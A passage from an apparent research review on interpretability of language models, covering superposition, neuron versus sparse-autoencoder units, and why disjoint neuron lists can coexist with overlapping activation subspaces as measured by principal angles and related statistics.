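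This alignment doesn't make residual-stream coordinates good units for measuring overlap. Kaul and colleagues found that the same coordinates are outliers for every input, and they suspect that these coordinates represent nothing meaningful about the input. If researchers ranked coordinates by activation size, the same outliers would appear on every task's list and make the tasks look more similar than they are.

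### Two features at right angles, and five that overlap

The other claim concerns where features lie in the hidden layer. Suppose two neurons represent two features, A and B. If A lies along the first neuron's axis and B along the second's, each neuron responds to one feature. Now rotate both directions by 45 degrees:

$$w_A = (0.71,\ 0.71), \qquad w_B = (-0.71,\ 0.71)$$

When only A is present, with strength 2, the activations are $(1.41, 1.41)$, and when only B is present, with the same strength, they are $(-1.41, 1.41)$. Both neurons now respond to both features, so they are polysemantic. But the two directions are still orthogonal, so the features do not interfere with each other. If both are present with strength 2, the activations are $(0, 2.83)$, and the dot product with $w_A$ is still 2. A list of important neurons would be the same for A and B even though their directions are orthogonal.

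This example requires a neuron that can take negative values, which gated neurons can do but ReLU neurons can't. If two features each produce only non-negative activations, their directions can be orthogonal only if they share no neurons. How freely features can share neurons while staying orthogonal therefore depends partly on the type of neuron.

Five features in two dimensions must overlap to some extent, because no more than two directions in a plane can be at right angles to one another. If we space five directions evenly, 72 degrees apart, each has a dot product of 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the other two. The squares of these values add up to 7.5 over all ordered pairs. Shi and colleagues show that this is the lowest possible total for five directions of length 1 in a plane.

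The network can still read the features if they rarely occur together. Suppose a readout takes the dot product with a feature's direction, subtracts 0.31 and sets negative results to zero. If only feature 1 is present, with strength 1, its readout is 0.69 and the other four are zero. But if features 1 and 3 are both present at that strength, their sum points along feature 2, which lies between them. Before the subtraction, the readouts are 0.19 for features 1 and 3 and 0.62 for feature 2. After it, only feature 2 has a positive readout, although it is absent.

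Elhage and colleagues observed this trade-off in small networks trained to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were often present together, the networks stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, meaning each was usually absent, the networks stored more of them, which caused some interference.

Shi and colleagues define a set of features as being in superposition if each feature's direction has a nonzero dot product with at least one other's, and if a single decoder can recover the value of every feature to within a chosen tolerance. The rotated pair does not meet this definition, because its directions are orthogonal. The five features meet it if they are sparse enough for a decoder to recover their values. A set with fewer features than dimensions can also meet the definition, so showing that a layer stores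 more features than it has dimensions also requires counting the recoverable features.

Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition, because they can appear even in a layer wide enough to give every feature its own neuron. Shi and colleagues describe work in which random starting weights placed several features on one neuron and the training conditions kept them there. Superposition does imply polysemantic neurons, since if a layer stores more features than it has neurons, at least one neuron must contribute to several of them.

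### Superposition on neuron axes

Superposed features can still be distributed across neurons in a structured way. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to store ten features in a hidden layer of five ReLU neurons. When features were often active, many neurons represented one feature each. As features became sparser, more neurons represented several, and some networks contained both kinds of neuron. Even then, each feature typically corresponded to a particular set of neurons.

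These networks made little use of the nonlinearity, so Elhage and colleagues also trained networks on a task that requires it, computing the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons. Again, the neurons represented single features when the features were common and several when they were sparse. Many neurons had a large weight for one main feature and smaller weights for a few others. Such a neuron's strongest activations come almost entirely from its main feature, while its weaker activations come from a mixture of features.

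Elhage and colleagues noted that this resembles neurons in real language models, but did not know how far the results would generalise. In the toy models, at least, superposition reduces alignment with the neuron axes but does not remove it.

### Neurons compared with sparse autoencoder features

If features are in superposition, researchers may want to find their directions and use those as units instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary, each of which is a candidate feature. Many researchers adopted SAEs because they believed neurons were too polysemantic for useful circuits.

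Arora and colleagues tested this belief on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They used four sentence patterns, such as "The secretaries near the cars", which should be followed by "have" rather than "has". They compared several kinds of unit, including neurons, coordinates of the MLP outputs, coordinates of the residual stream and SAE features. For each pattern, they scored the units on 300 pairs of singular and plural sentences and tested the resulting circuits on 40 new pairs.

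For each kind of unit, they kept the highest scorers as the circuit and replaced the rest with their average activations. They calculated faithfulness as Hanna and colleagues did, which here means the share of the model's preference for the right verb that remains. They also replaced only the circuit and measured how much of the preference remained. An ideal circuit scores 1 on the first test and 0 on the second.

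Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits made of MLP output coordinates, even though the same block has fewer output coordinates than neurons. This is strong evidence that the neuron basis is useful, because the outputs are a linear function of the activations. Arora and colleagues suggest that the elementwise nonlinearity is the reason for the difference in circuit size. Randomly rotating the hidden activations would be a cleaner test, since it would change the axes without changing their number.

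Neurons still did somewhat worse than SAE features when Arora and colleagues scored them with integrated gradients, a gradient-averaging method like the one Hanna and colleagues used. They closed the gap with RelP, which computes gradients after replacing the model's nonlinear steps with simpler approximations for each input. About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons then gave near-perfect results on both tests. The number of distinct neurons may be smaller, because they count a neuron once for each token position where it matters.

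The main results also held in two Gemma 2 models, and neurons still gave much smaller circuits when the researchers scored them without paired sentences. But all these tests concern one family of tasks, subject-verb agreement, which is an easy case for neurons. Grammatical number is common, has only two values in these sentences and must be right almost every time a model produces a present-tense verb, so dedicated neurons would be useful. The tests also leave the attention blocks in place, so the 200 neurons are not a complete mechanism for agreement.

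A small circuit doesn't show that its neurons represent only one thing, either. One of the highest-scoring neurons in the agreement circuit is important for agreement, but not exclusively. It takes negative values on plural subjects in English. Its positive values are less clear, but seem to occur on plural forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese.

Because neurons perform as well as those SAE features, researchers have little reason to prefer the SAE features for this task. But equal performance also does not show that either set of units matches the model's own features. Shi and colleagues cite work in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

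### Beyond subject–verb agreement

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for small groups of neurons without choosing the tasks in advance. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on ten million prompts and grouped neurons that were important to the same prompts more often than would be expected from how often each was important on its own. They then tested the groups on new prompts. Removing a group had to change the model's prediction substantially, and keeping it while removing nearly all other neurons in the same layers had to preserve the prediction.

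One group has six neurons across six layers and promotes words that begin with a vowel after "an". Those layers contain 86,016 neurons in total. Shilov and colleagues measured changes in the prediction with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the probabilities stay the same. The median divergence was 4.99 when they removed the six neurons. It was only 0.053 when they kept those six, plus four neurons that are active on most kinds of text, and removed all the others in those layers.

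The method found thousands of groups, for tasks including grammar, fixed phrases, copying and arithmetic. But groups of up to 128 neurons accounted for the contribution of at least one layer on only 10.3% of new prompts, and of at least 12 layers on 3.3%. Random groups accounted for at least one layer on 3%. Shilov and colleagues speculate that models reserve small groups of neurons for frequent computations that need precise answers, such as grammatical agreement. If so, the agreement tasks that Arora and colleagues tested are among the most likely to rely on small groups of neurons.

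Small neuron groups may explain the model's behavior on more than the 10.3% of prompts this method found, so the remaining 90% do not necessarily depend on widely distributed activity. The method examined only the last token and could have missed groups that its prompts rarely activated. At each level of detail, it also assigned every neuron to a single group, although a neuron may belong to several.

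*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found that many transcoder features closely matched a single neuron in both what they read and what they wrote. Transcoders resemble SAEs but learn to reproduce an MLP block's output from its input. In the late layers of Gemma models, the features that matched a neuron accounted for 58% of all feature activations in the smallest model and 83% in the largest.

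The features that matched neurons were also more consistent between training runs. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders twice from different random starting points, most of the features that appeared both times matched neurons, at nearly every dictionary size. In a dictionary of a million features, only about 22,000 recurred, which is close to the number of units in the layer (20,480, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately).

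But dictionary features captured some things that neurons did not. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 two-word phrases and checked whether the best unit for each phrase responded most strongly to that phrase. The best dictionary feature did so for 75.6% of the phrases, and the best neuron for almost none. Gemma 3 4B used three polysemantic neurons for the concept "red", while transcoder features that combined two to four neurons represented it more cleanly. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model itself uses such combinations as features.

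The pattern that Elhage and colleagues saw in toy models also appeared in real ones. A neuron's strongest activations were about as easy to interpret as those of a transcoder feature, but its activations across the full range were noticeably harder to interpret. Neurons are thus better units of analysis than their reputation suggests, particularly in later layers and at high activations, but many also have weaker roles that their strongest activations do not reveal.

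### Reading a list of neurons

Han and colleagues measured overlap in the MLP hidden layer, where the neuron axes have a special role. No rotation of that layer could change their results while leaving the model's computation intact. The finer units in Hanna and colleagues' study are instead coordinates of head and block outputs. Rotating those outputs and adjusting the surrounding weights could change the overlap between two tasks without changing the model's behavior. Hanna and colleagues' results for connections between whole heads and blocks do not depend on the choice of coordinates.

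Even in the hidden layer, a neuron that matters to a task may not be the unit through which that task shares information with other tasks. If a neuron represents one main feature and several weaker ones, a strict cutoff will tend to include it only for tasks that use the main feature. A looser cutoff will also include it for tasks that use the weaker features. This could be one reason Han and colleagues' longer lists overlapped more across domains.

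Neurons can also substitute for one another. In the six-neuron group for "an", one neuron in layer 14 restores most of the effect when the other five are missing, but removing only that neuron makes almost no difference because the others compensate. Shilov and colleagues suggest that some groups may consist of neurons that repeatedly reinforce one or two shared directions across layers. In such a group, those directions would carry the information, and two tasks could use them through different neurons.

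## Why neuron lists and subspaces can disagree

In one case, separate neurons do guarantee separate subspaces. Suppose that task A activates only the neurons in a set $S_A$, that task B activates only those in a set $S_B$, and that the two sets have no neuron in common. For any activation vector $a$ from task A and any vector $b$ from task B,

$$a \cdot b = \sum_i a_i b_i = 0$$

because every term contains a zero. Adding or scaling vectors from one task never brings in the other task's neurons, so every direction in A's subspace is orthogonal to every direction in B's.

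Subtracting each task's own average activity doesn't change this, since that average is nonzero only on the task's own neurons, but subtracting a joint average does. If A's activity is $(1, 0)$ and B's is $(0, 1)$, the joint average is $(0.5, 0.5)$. Subtracting it gives $(0.5, -0.5)$ and $(-0.5, 0.5)$, which lie on a single line through the origin. Researchers who compare subspaces therefore need to state which average they subtracted.

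If two tasks have disjoint top-neuron sets, they can share a subspace of the hidden layer only through activity outside those sets. Any other sharing must occur in a different space, such as the residual stream.

A lot of activity usually falls outside the sets. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, point out that the gated neurons of current models rarely produce exact zeros, so nearly every neuron is at least slightly active on nearly every token. They measured how many of the smallest activations they could set to zero before a model's performance fell by more than 1%. For LLaDA-8B, a language model that writes by gradually filling in masked text, the average was about 68% of the hidden-layer activations. Staying within that limit therefore took about a third of the activations, whereas Han and colleagues'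 lists contain 0.1% of the neurons. The comparison is loose, because benchmark performance also depends on the general-purpose neurons that paired prompts cancel out, but it shows how much activity a short list can leave out.

### A shared direction spread over every neuron

Consider a layer of 10,000 neurons and a direction with a weight of 0.01 on each of them. Its squared length is $10{,}000 \times 0.01^2 = 1$. Both tasks use this direction, and each task also adds 0.05 on ten neurons of its own. The two activity vectors then have these weights:

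| Neurons | Number | Weight in task A | Weight in task B | Contribution to the dot product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's own | 10 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| B's own | 10 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.006 |
| All others | 9,980 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.998 |

A and B share none of their ten most active neurons, so the Jaccard index of their lists at a 0.1% cutoff is zero. But the dot product of the two vectors is 1.010 and each has a squared length of 1.035, so the cosine between them is $1.010/1.035$, or 0.976, which means they are less than 13 degrees apart.

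The lists miss the shared direction because its weight on any one neuron is small, even though the weights together account for nearly all of the activity. The ten neurons on a task's list contribute $10 \times 0.06^2 = 0.036$ of the direction's squared length of 1.035, or about 3.5%.

Ablating the listed neurons wouldn't reveal the shared direction either. Setting A's ten neurons to zero while the model performs task B reduces activity along the shared direction by only 0.1%. If each task also needs its own ten neurons to produce the right answer, ablating either task's neurons would disrupt that task but not the other. A researcher would then see a double dissociation even though the two tasks have almost parallel activity.

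The shared direction carries information only if the activity along it varies with the input. We can assume that each task's vector is multiplied by a number that changes between prompts, such as the size of a quantity in the prompt. If the shared component were the same on every prompt, subtracting each task's average would remove it.

Wider layers make such a direction harder to find. A direction of length 1 spread evenly over $N$ neurons has a weight of $1/\sqrt{N}$ on each. Each layer of Qwen2.5-32B, one of the models that Han and colleagues studied, has 27,648 neurons, so the weight would be about 0.006. Even a little task-specific activity on a few neurons would push those neurons above all the others in the ranking.

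Nothing here implies that real models contain a direction this evenly spread. The example only shows that disjoint lists are compatible with one.

### How much of the activity the lists must cover

A neuron list doesn't show how much of a task's activity lies on the listed neurons. The list's coverage is the fraction of the activity vector's squared length that those neurons hold. If two tasks have disjoint lists, their activity vectors are orthogonal at 100% coverage but can be almost parallel at 3.5%. A short argument about angles gives the limit for values in between.

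The argument uses the triangle inequality for angles: the angle between two vectors is at most the sum of their angles to a third. Cosines do not follow this rule, as Schubert explains in *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity* (2021), so the derivation must use angles and convert to cosines at the end.

Let $a$ and $b$ be the activity vectors of tasks A and B, rescaled to length 1. Let $a'$ be $a$ with every coordinate outside A's neuron list set to zero, and let $b'$ be the same for $b$ and B's list. If each list has coverage $1 - e$, then $a'$ has length $\sqrt{1-e}$, which is also the cosine of the angle $\theta$ between $a$ and $a'$, so $\sin\theta = \sqrt{e}$. The angle between $b$ and $b'$ is also $\theta$. Because the lists are disjoint, $a'$ and $b'$ are perpendicular.

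One way to get from $a'$ to $b'$ is to go through $a$ and then $b$, and the triangle inequality requires the angles along this route to add up to at least 90 degrees:

$$90^\circ \le \theta + \angle(a, b) + \theta$$

The angle between $a$ and $b$ is therefore at least $90^\circ - 2\theta$. As long as $\theta$ is no more than 45 degrees, which means that $e$ is no more than 0.5, we can take the cosine of both sides:

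$$\cos\angle(a,b) \le \sin 2\theta = 2\sin\theta\cos\theta = 2\sqrt{e(1-e)}$$

| Coverage of each list | Largest possible cosine | Smallest possible angle |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.20 | 78° |
| 95% | 0.44 | 64° |
| 90% | 0.60 | 53° |
| 80% | 0.80 | 37° |
| 50% or less | 1 | 0° |

The limit is weak. Even if each list holds 90% of its task's activity, the cosine can reach 0.6. For example, with two neurons, $a$ could be $(0.949, 0.316)$ and $b$ could be $(0.316, 0.949)$. The first neuron holds 90% of $a$'s squared length and the second holds 90% of $b$'s, so the top-1 lists are disjoint. But each neuron has a large weight in one task and a moderate weight in the other, so each contributes 0.3 to the dot product, for a total of 0.6. This example reaches the limit, so no argument from coverage alone could lower it.

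At a coverage of 50%, two nearly identical vectors can have disjoint neuron lists. If both vectors are approximately $(0.707, 0.707)$, a tiny difference between them can put a different neuron first in each ranking.

The same limit applies if the vectors point in nearly opposite directions, because a subspace extends both ways from the origin. If two vectors are 170 degrees apart, their lines are only 10 degrees apart. In *Angles, triangle inequalities, correlation matrices and metric-preserving and subadditive functions*, Castano, Paksoy and Zhang (2014) prove the triangle inequality for angles between lines as well as between vectors, so we can replace the cosine in the formula with its absolute value.

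Real lists usually share some neurons. To apply the formula to them, we can remove the shared neurons from both lists and measure the coverage of the rest. For Han and colleagues' cross-domain comparisons, this would remove about 6% of each list on average. If those neurons held a large part of the activity, the remaining coverage could fall below 50%, and we could not infer anything about the angle from the low overlap.

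### From single directions to subspaces

A task usually has activity in several directions, so the comparison is between two subspaces. The cosine of the smallest angle between them is the largest dot product between a unit vector from one and a unit vector from the other. This is the first step in the definition of principal angles in *Foundations of a Multi-way Spectral Clustering Framework for Hybrid Linear Modeling* (2008). If every unit vector in A's subspace has a coverage of at least $1 - e$ on A's list, and every unit vector in B's subspace has at least that coverage on B's list, then the limit of $2\sqrt{e(1-e)}$ on the dot product holds for every such pair, including the pair with the smallest angle.

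The limit on the cosine requires the condition to hold for every unit vector in each subspace, not just for the task's total variance. Suppose that 99% of A's variance lies along a direction on A's own neurons and the remaining 1% lies along a direction spread thinly over the whole layer. Suppose the same is true of B, and that the second direction is the same for both tasks. Each list then covers at least 99% of its task's total variance, but the subspaces share a direction, so their smallest angle is zero and its cosine is 1, well above 0.2.

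Averaging over the whole task hides poorly covered directions, so the relevant measure is the lowest coverage of any direction in the task's subspace. If the columns of $Q$ are an orthonormal basis of that subspace, and $Q_S$ contains only the rows of $Q$ for the listed neurons, the lowest coverage is the square of the smallest singular value of $Q_S$. This singular value is the length of the shortest vector that $Q_S$ can produce from a vector of length 1. It is easy to compute, but it depends on how many directions the subspace includes. Including every direction with even slight activity would push the lowest coverage close to zero for almost any short list of neurons.

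A shared direction with 1% of the variance might also be useless to the model, which coverage cannot reveal.

### Reporting coverage

Studies of neuron overlap should report coverage (how much of the activity the listed neurons account for) along with the size of the lists, because the Jaccard index alone doesn't limit how closely two tasks' activity can align. Han and colleagues report list sizes but not coverage.

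A rule that Szatkowski and colleagues use could serve this purpose. They keep the most active neurons until these account for a chosen share of the summed absolute activations, rather than keeping a fixed number. They also tried summing squared activations, which gives coverage in the sense used here, and found that the choice made little difference to how much could be removed from a model. A study of overlap could use the squared version to build lists that each cover, say, 95% of their task's activity. The lists would have different lengths, but if they were disjoint, the angle between the two tasks' activity vectors would be at least 64 degrees.

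In the 10,000-neuron example, this rule would expose the problem. Covering even 90% of either task's activity takes 8,965 neurons, and two lists that long from the same layer must share most of their neurons.

Coverage can also be misleadingly high. Szatkowski and colleagues found that in some layers of Gemma 3 27B, a few very large values probably accounted for most of the length of one of the vectors that make up the gated activations. If such a value stays the same whatever the prompt, it raises the coverage of any list that includes its neuron, even though it carries no information about the task. Subtracting each neuron's average activity before measuring coverage would avoid this.

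### Why attribution and activity produce different lists

Coverage depends on activity, but most of the lists discussed so far rank neurons by attribution scores, which multiply the change in a neuron's activation by its gradient. Ranking the same neurons by activity can give a different order. For example, if one neuron's activation changes by 5 and its gradient is 0.01, it scores 0.05. If another's changes by 0.5 and its gradient is 0.4, it scores 0.2 and ranks higher, although it accounts for only 1% of the two neurons' combined squared change.

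Scores that do not compare two prompts have the same property. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) multiplies each neuron's activation by the gradient of the answer's probability, a product it derives as an approximation of the effect of setting the neuron to zero.

A list ranked by attribution can therefore identify very well which neurons affect an answer and still cover very little of the activity. The roughly 200 neurons that nearly suffice for subject–verb agreement in Arora and colleagues' study may be an example. Their near-perfect faithfulness doesn't limit the angle between agreement and any other task, because faithfulness doesn't measure their share of the activity's squared length.

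The mismatch also affects subspaces. A subspace computed from activity mainly captures whatever varies most, even if the model never uses that variation for the task. Two tasks could share such a subspace simply because their prompts have similar lengths or topics. If the neuron lists are disjoint but the subspaces overlap, the tasks may share activity patterns that don't affect the answers.

Ranking neurons by attribution can also miss a direction spread thinly across many neurons. Suppose, in the 10,000-neuron example, that the answer depends only on activity along the shared direction, so that every neuron has a gradient of 0.01. Compared with a baseline of zero activity, each of A's own ten neurons scores 0.0006 and every other neuron scores 0.0001. The ten again rank highest, but together they account for only 0.6% of the total effect.

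Real neuron rankings are also less reliable further down, where the neurons of a thinly spread direction would be. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) ranked the neurons of Pythia-1B, a small language model, by their direct effect on the output and again by an effect that also includes their influence through later MLP blocks. The two rankings shared 42 of their top 50 neurons but only 356 of their top 1,024.

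The same study reports a behavioural counterpart of coverage. It added 1,024 neurons to a circuit of attention heads and measured what share of the resulting improvement came from the 16 highest-ranked neurons. The share was low early in training and high later. Comparing top-16 lists for two tasks would therefore be much more informative for the finished model than for an early version.

### Different neurons that write to the same subspace

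Everything so far concerns one hidden layer. Even if two tasks produce orthogonal activity there, that activity can lie along the same directions in the residual stream.

In the simplest case, task A uses one neuron, task B uses another, and both neurons have the same write direction $w$. The hidden-layer vectors $(s, 0)$ and $(0, t)$ are orthogonal, but the block's outputs, $s\,w$ and $t\,w$, lie on the same line. If the write directions are opposite, the outputs still lie on one line, but one of them has its sign flipped.

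No two neurons need to have parallel write directions for this to happen with larger groups. Suppose that task A's two neurons write along $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ and task B's two neurons write along $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(-0.8, 0.6)$. Both pairs can reach every point in the plane. If A's neurons have activations of 1 and 2, the block adds $(1, 2)$ to the stream. If B's neurons have activations of 2.2 and 0.4, it adds

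$$2.2 \times (0.6, 0.8) + 0.4 \times (-0.8, 0.6) = (1, 2)$$

A later layer receives the same vector whichever pair of neurons writes it. Ablating one pair would disrupt only one task, but removing the plane they share from the residual stream would disrupt both.

In general, if $w_i$ is the write direction of neuron $i$, the dot product between the two tasks' outputs is

$$\sum_i \sum_j a_i\, b_j\, (w_i \cdot w_j)$$

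The hidden-layer dot product includes only the terms in which $i$ and $j$ are the same neuron. The output dot product also includes terms for pairs of different neurons. These sum to zero only if the neurons' write directions are orthogonal or the terms happen to cancel. Disjoint neuron lists do not constrain these terms.

Two random directions in a stream of 4,096 dimensions have a typical cosine of about 0.016, so a large overlap between two tasks' outputs would suggest that training had aligned them. But long neuron lists can give a false impression of sharing. If each list contains 2,500 neurons with linearly independent write directions, the subspaces spanned by the two lists must share at least 904 dimensions, because 2,500 + 2,500 exceeds 4,096 by 904. A fair comparison therefore uses what the neurons actually write during each task, which may fill only a small part of the space they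 could reach.

Comparing outputs also lets us compare neurons in different layers. Han and colleagues' lists pool neurons from every layer, but the angle between activity in layer 10 and activity in layer 40 is undefined because each hidden layer has its own axes. Both layers add to the same residual stream, so the outputs of two neurons in different layers can point in the same direction, although the layers between them receive only the earlier neuron's output, not the later one's.

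Researchers have observed different neurons feeding a shared subspace in multilingual models. The overlap between top neurons can also vary between layers of one network. *Mechanistic Interpretability Reveals Shared Causal Subspaces in Brain-to-Speech Decoders* (2026) found that it was at or below chance in convolutional layers and far above chance in recurrent layers.

### The same neurons in orthogonal directions

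Conversely, tasks can use the same neurons but orthogonal directions, as with the two features rotated by 45 degrees. With four neurons, suppose task A's activity lies along $(1, 1, 1, 1)$ and task B's along $(1, -1, 1, -1)$. Both tasks use all four neurons equally, but their directions are orthogonal because the dot product is $1 - 1 + 1 - 1 = 0$. Two more directions, $(1, 1, -1, -1)$ and $(1, -1, -1, 1)$, are orthogonal to these and to each other. Four tasks could therefore use every neuron equally with no two sharing a direction.

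ReLU neurons cannot produce the negative activations in this example, but their activity can vary around an average in the same pattern. Suppose all four neurons have an average activation of 2. During task A, they rise to $(3, 3, 3, 3)$ and fall to $(1, 1, 1, 1)$ together. During task B, they alternate between $(3, 1, 3, 1)$ and $(1, 3, 1, 3)$. These activations are all positive, but their deviations from the average lie along $(1, 1, 1, 1)$ in task A and along $(1, -1, 1, -1)$ in task B.

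A later layer can read the two tasks separately. A readout along $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$ gives 2 for task A's original vector and 0 for task B's, and a readout along $(0.5, -0.5, 0.5, -0.5)$ gives the reverse. The same holds for thousands of neurons. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* points out that a rotation can spread two independent computations across every neuron while keeping their subspaces distinct. In recordings from the human hippocampus, *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* (2026) found separable subspaces for different agents' positions but no sign of separate groups of neurons.

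Ablating single neurons would make these tasks look inseparable. Setting the first neuron to zero turns A's vector into $(0, 1, 1, 1)$ and lowers its readout from 2 to 1.5. B's readout falls by the same amount. The ablation also creates interference, because A's vector now gives −0.5 on B's readout instead of 0. By contrast, removing the direction $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$ eliminates A's activity and leaves B's unchanged.

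## Principal angles and other measures of subspace overlap

Principal angles measure how closely the directions used by two tasks align, regardless of which neurons carry the activity. They are the successive smallest angles between two subspaces, all 0 degrees if the subspaces coincide and all 90 degrees if they are orthogonal. Rotating the whole activation space can change which neurons rank highest for each task, but it doesn't change these angles. Principal angles can therefore reveal a shared direction spread across thousands of weakly active neurons, or two orthogonal directions within the same few neurons.

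Principal angles and other measures of subspace overlap can be misleading, because the result depends on how many directions a researcher keeps for each task, and its interpretation depends on how much overlap unrelated tasks would show.

### From activations to angles

The researcher collects activation vectors for each task from the same layer and token position, subtracts the task's average vector, and runs principal component analysis (PCA) for each task. PCA finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to it, and so on. The first $k$ directions, the task's top components, become the columns of an orthonormal matrix, $A$ for one task and $B$ for the other. If the activation vectors have $d$ coordinates, each matrix has $d$ rows and $k$ columns.

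The product $A^\top B$ is a $k \times k$ table of dot products between the two sets of directions. Its singular values $\sigma_i$ are the cosines of the principal angles:

$$\cos\theta_i = \sigma_i(A^\top B)$$

This works because every unit vector in the first subspace has the form $Ax$, and every unit vector in the second has the form $By$, where $x$ and $y$ have length 1. Their dot product is $x^\top (A^\top B)\, y$, and its maximum is the largest singular value of $A^\top B$. The next angle comes from repeating the search among vectors orthogonal to the pair already found, which gives the next singular value. *JIVEAdapter* (2026), a paper on adapting one model to several tasks, proves this and credits the result to Björck and Golub (1973).

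For example, let task A's directions be $(1,0,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0,0)$, and let task B's be $(0.8, 0, 0.6, 0)$ and $(0, 0.6, 0, 0.8)$. The table of dot products has 0.8 and 0.6 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the principal angles are about 37 and 53 degrees. If we describe B's plane by the sum and difference of its two directions, each divided by $\sqrt{2}$, the dot products become 0.57, 0.57, 0.42 and −0.42, but the singular values are still 0.8 and 0.6. Individual dot products between components depend on which basis describes the subspace, so they mean little.

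### Summaries and their chance levels

Researchers usually reduce the $k$ angles to one number. *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (2026), which examines how image-recognition networks represent quantities, uses the smallest angle. The smallest angle shows whether two subspaces share any direction, but it is zero even if they share only one direction out of 50.

Other studies average over all the angles. The mean cosine in the four-dimensional example is 0.7, and the mean squared cosine is $(0.64 + 0.36)/2 = 0.5$. The mean squared cosine is easier to interpret because it is the share of squared length that a direction picked at random in one subspace keeps, on average, when projected onto the other. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026), a study of geometry in language models, calls it projector overlap and also reports the mean angle. When two subspaces have different numbers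 of dimensions, the study reduces the larger one to match the smaller.

The mean squared cosine also has a simple chance level. A random unit vector in $d$ dimensions has $d$ squared coordinates that add up to 1, so each is $1/d$ on average. A fixed $k$-dimensional subspace captures $k$ of them, or $k/d$ of the squared length. The expected mean squared cosine between two random $k$-dimensional subspaces is therefore $k/d$, the value that *Keep It CALM* (2026), a study of unsafe content in image generation, gives for its overlap measure. With $k = 16$ and $d = 4096$,

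$$\frac{k}{d} = \frac{16}{4096} \approx 0.0039$$

An overlap of 0.05 is 13 times this chance level, though it looks negligible on a scale from 0 to 1. For the mean cosine, 0.05 is roughly the chance level. A paper that reports "overlap" therefore needs to state which average it used.

The smallest angle has a different chance level because it is the best match among many. For large random subspaces with $r = k/d$ at most one half, the largest squared cosine is close to $4r(1-r)$. The table applies this formula to a space of 4,096 dimensions.

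| Dimensions kept per task | Expected mean squared cosine | Typical smallest angle |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.004 | 83° |
| 256 | 0.063 | 61° |
| 1,024 | 0.25 | 30° |
| 2,048 | 0.5 | 0° |

Judged against random subspaces of the same dimension, a smallest angle of 60 degrees would be strong evidence of alignment between two 16-dimensional subspaces but no evidence of alignment between two 256-dimensional ones. The subspaces for two unrelated tasks in a wide layer should be almost orthogonal by default, so an overlap near zero does not show that training separated them.

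### Directions with little variance

Principal angles treat every direction in a subspace alike, even if one carries most of the activity and another carries almost none. Suppose task A has 95% of its variance along the direction $(1,1,0,0)$ and 5% along $(0,0,1,1)$, and task B has the reverse. At $k = 2$, the two tasks span the same plane and both principal angles are 0 degrees. At $k = 1$, the comparison includes only each task's main direction, and the angle is 90 degrees. Whether the subspaces appear identical or orthogonal therefore depends on $k$.

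The alignment index, which neuroscientists introduced for recordings from motor cortex, takes variance into account. It is the variance of one task captured by the other task's top components, divided by the variance captured by its own:

$$\text{alignment index} = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(A^\top C_B A)}{\operatorname{tr}(B^\top C_B B)}$$

Here $C_B$ is task B's covariance matrix, which describes how B's activity varies along every direction, and each trace (the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries) is the total variance along $k$ directions. In the example at $k = 1$, A's main direction captures 5% of B's variance and B's own captures 95%, so the index is $0.05/0.95$, or about 0.05. The index describes the overlap better than the 90-degree angle does, because it reflects the small amount of activity the tasks share. But at $k = 2$ the index is 1, because either task's plane captures all of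 B's variance.

The alignment index's advantage over principal angles is clearer when the subspaces overlap only in part. Suppose A's top two components are the first two axes, and B's are the first and third. The principal angles are 0 and 90 degrees, so the mean squared cosine is 0.5. These values stay the same however B's variance is split between its two axes, but the alignment index is 0.95 if 95% of the variance lies along the first axis and 0.05 if 95% lies along the third.

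The index also depends on which task supplies the components. Suppose task A has 60% of its variance along the first axis and 40% along the second, while all of task B's variance lies along the second. A's top component then captures none of B's variance, but B's top component captures 67% ($0.4/0.6$) as much of A's variance as A's own top component does. A study that reports only one of these numbers could call the tasks separate or substantially aligned, depending on which number it reports.

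Data-weighted subspace similarity avoids choosing $k$ altogether. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, developed it to compare attention heads rather than tasks. Each head has a weight matrix $W$ that reads from the residual stream and writes back to it. They rescale the stream's axes according to how much real activations vary along each, so that weights along unused axes count for little. They then form $M = W^\top W$, which describes what the head reads and how strongly, and compare two heads by the cosine between their matrices:

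$$S(M_1, M_2) = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(M_1 M_2)}{\lVert M_1 \rVert_F\, \lVert M_2 \rVert_F}$$

The denominator contains each matrix's length if we treat its entries as one long vector. The score is 1 if the heads read the same directions in the same proportions and 0 if they read orthogonal ones. Using $WW^\top$ instead compares what the heads write.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the measure to a four-layer language model in which several heads of one layer attend to the previous token. These heads could be copying the same or different information. Compared with random matrices, the similarity between what the heads read was about the same or slightly lower, and the similarity between what they wrote was about the same or slightly higher. The researchers consider this weak evidence that the heads handle mostly distinct information.

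The same cosine can compare two tasks if their covariance matrices replace $M_1$ and $M_2$. For the tasks with the 95% and 5% split, the cosine is $0.095/0.905$, or about 0.10, and computing it doesn't require choosing between one dimension and two.

### Choosing the number of dimensions

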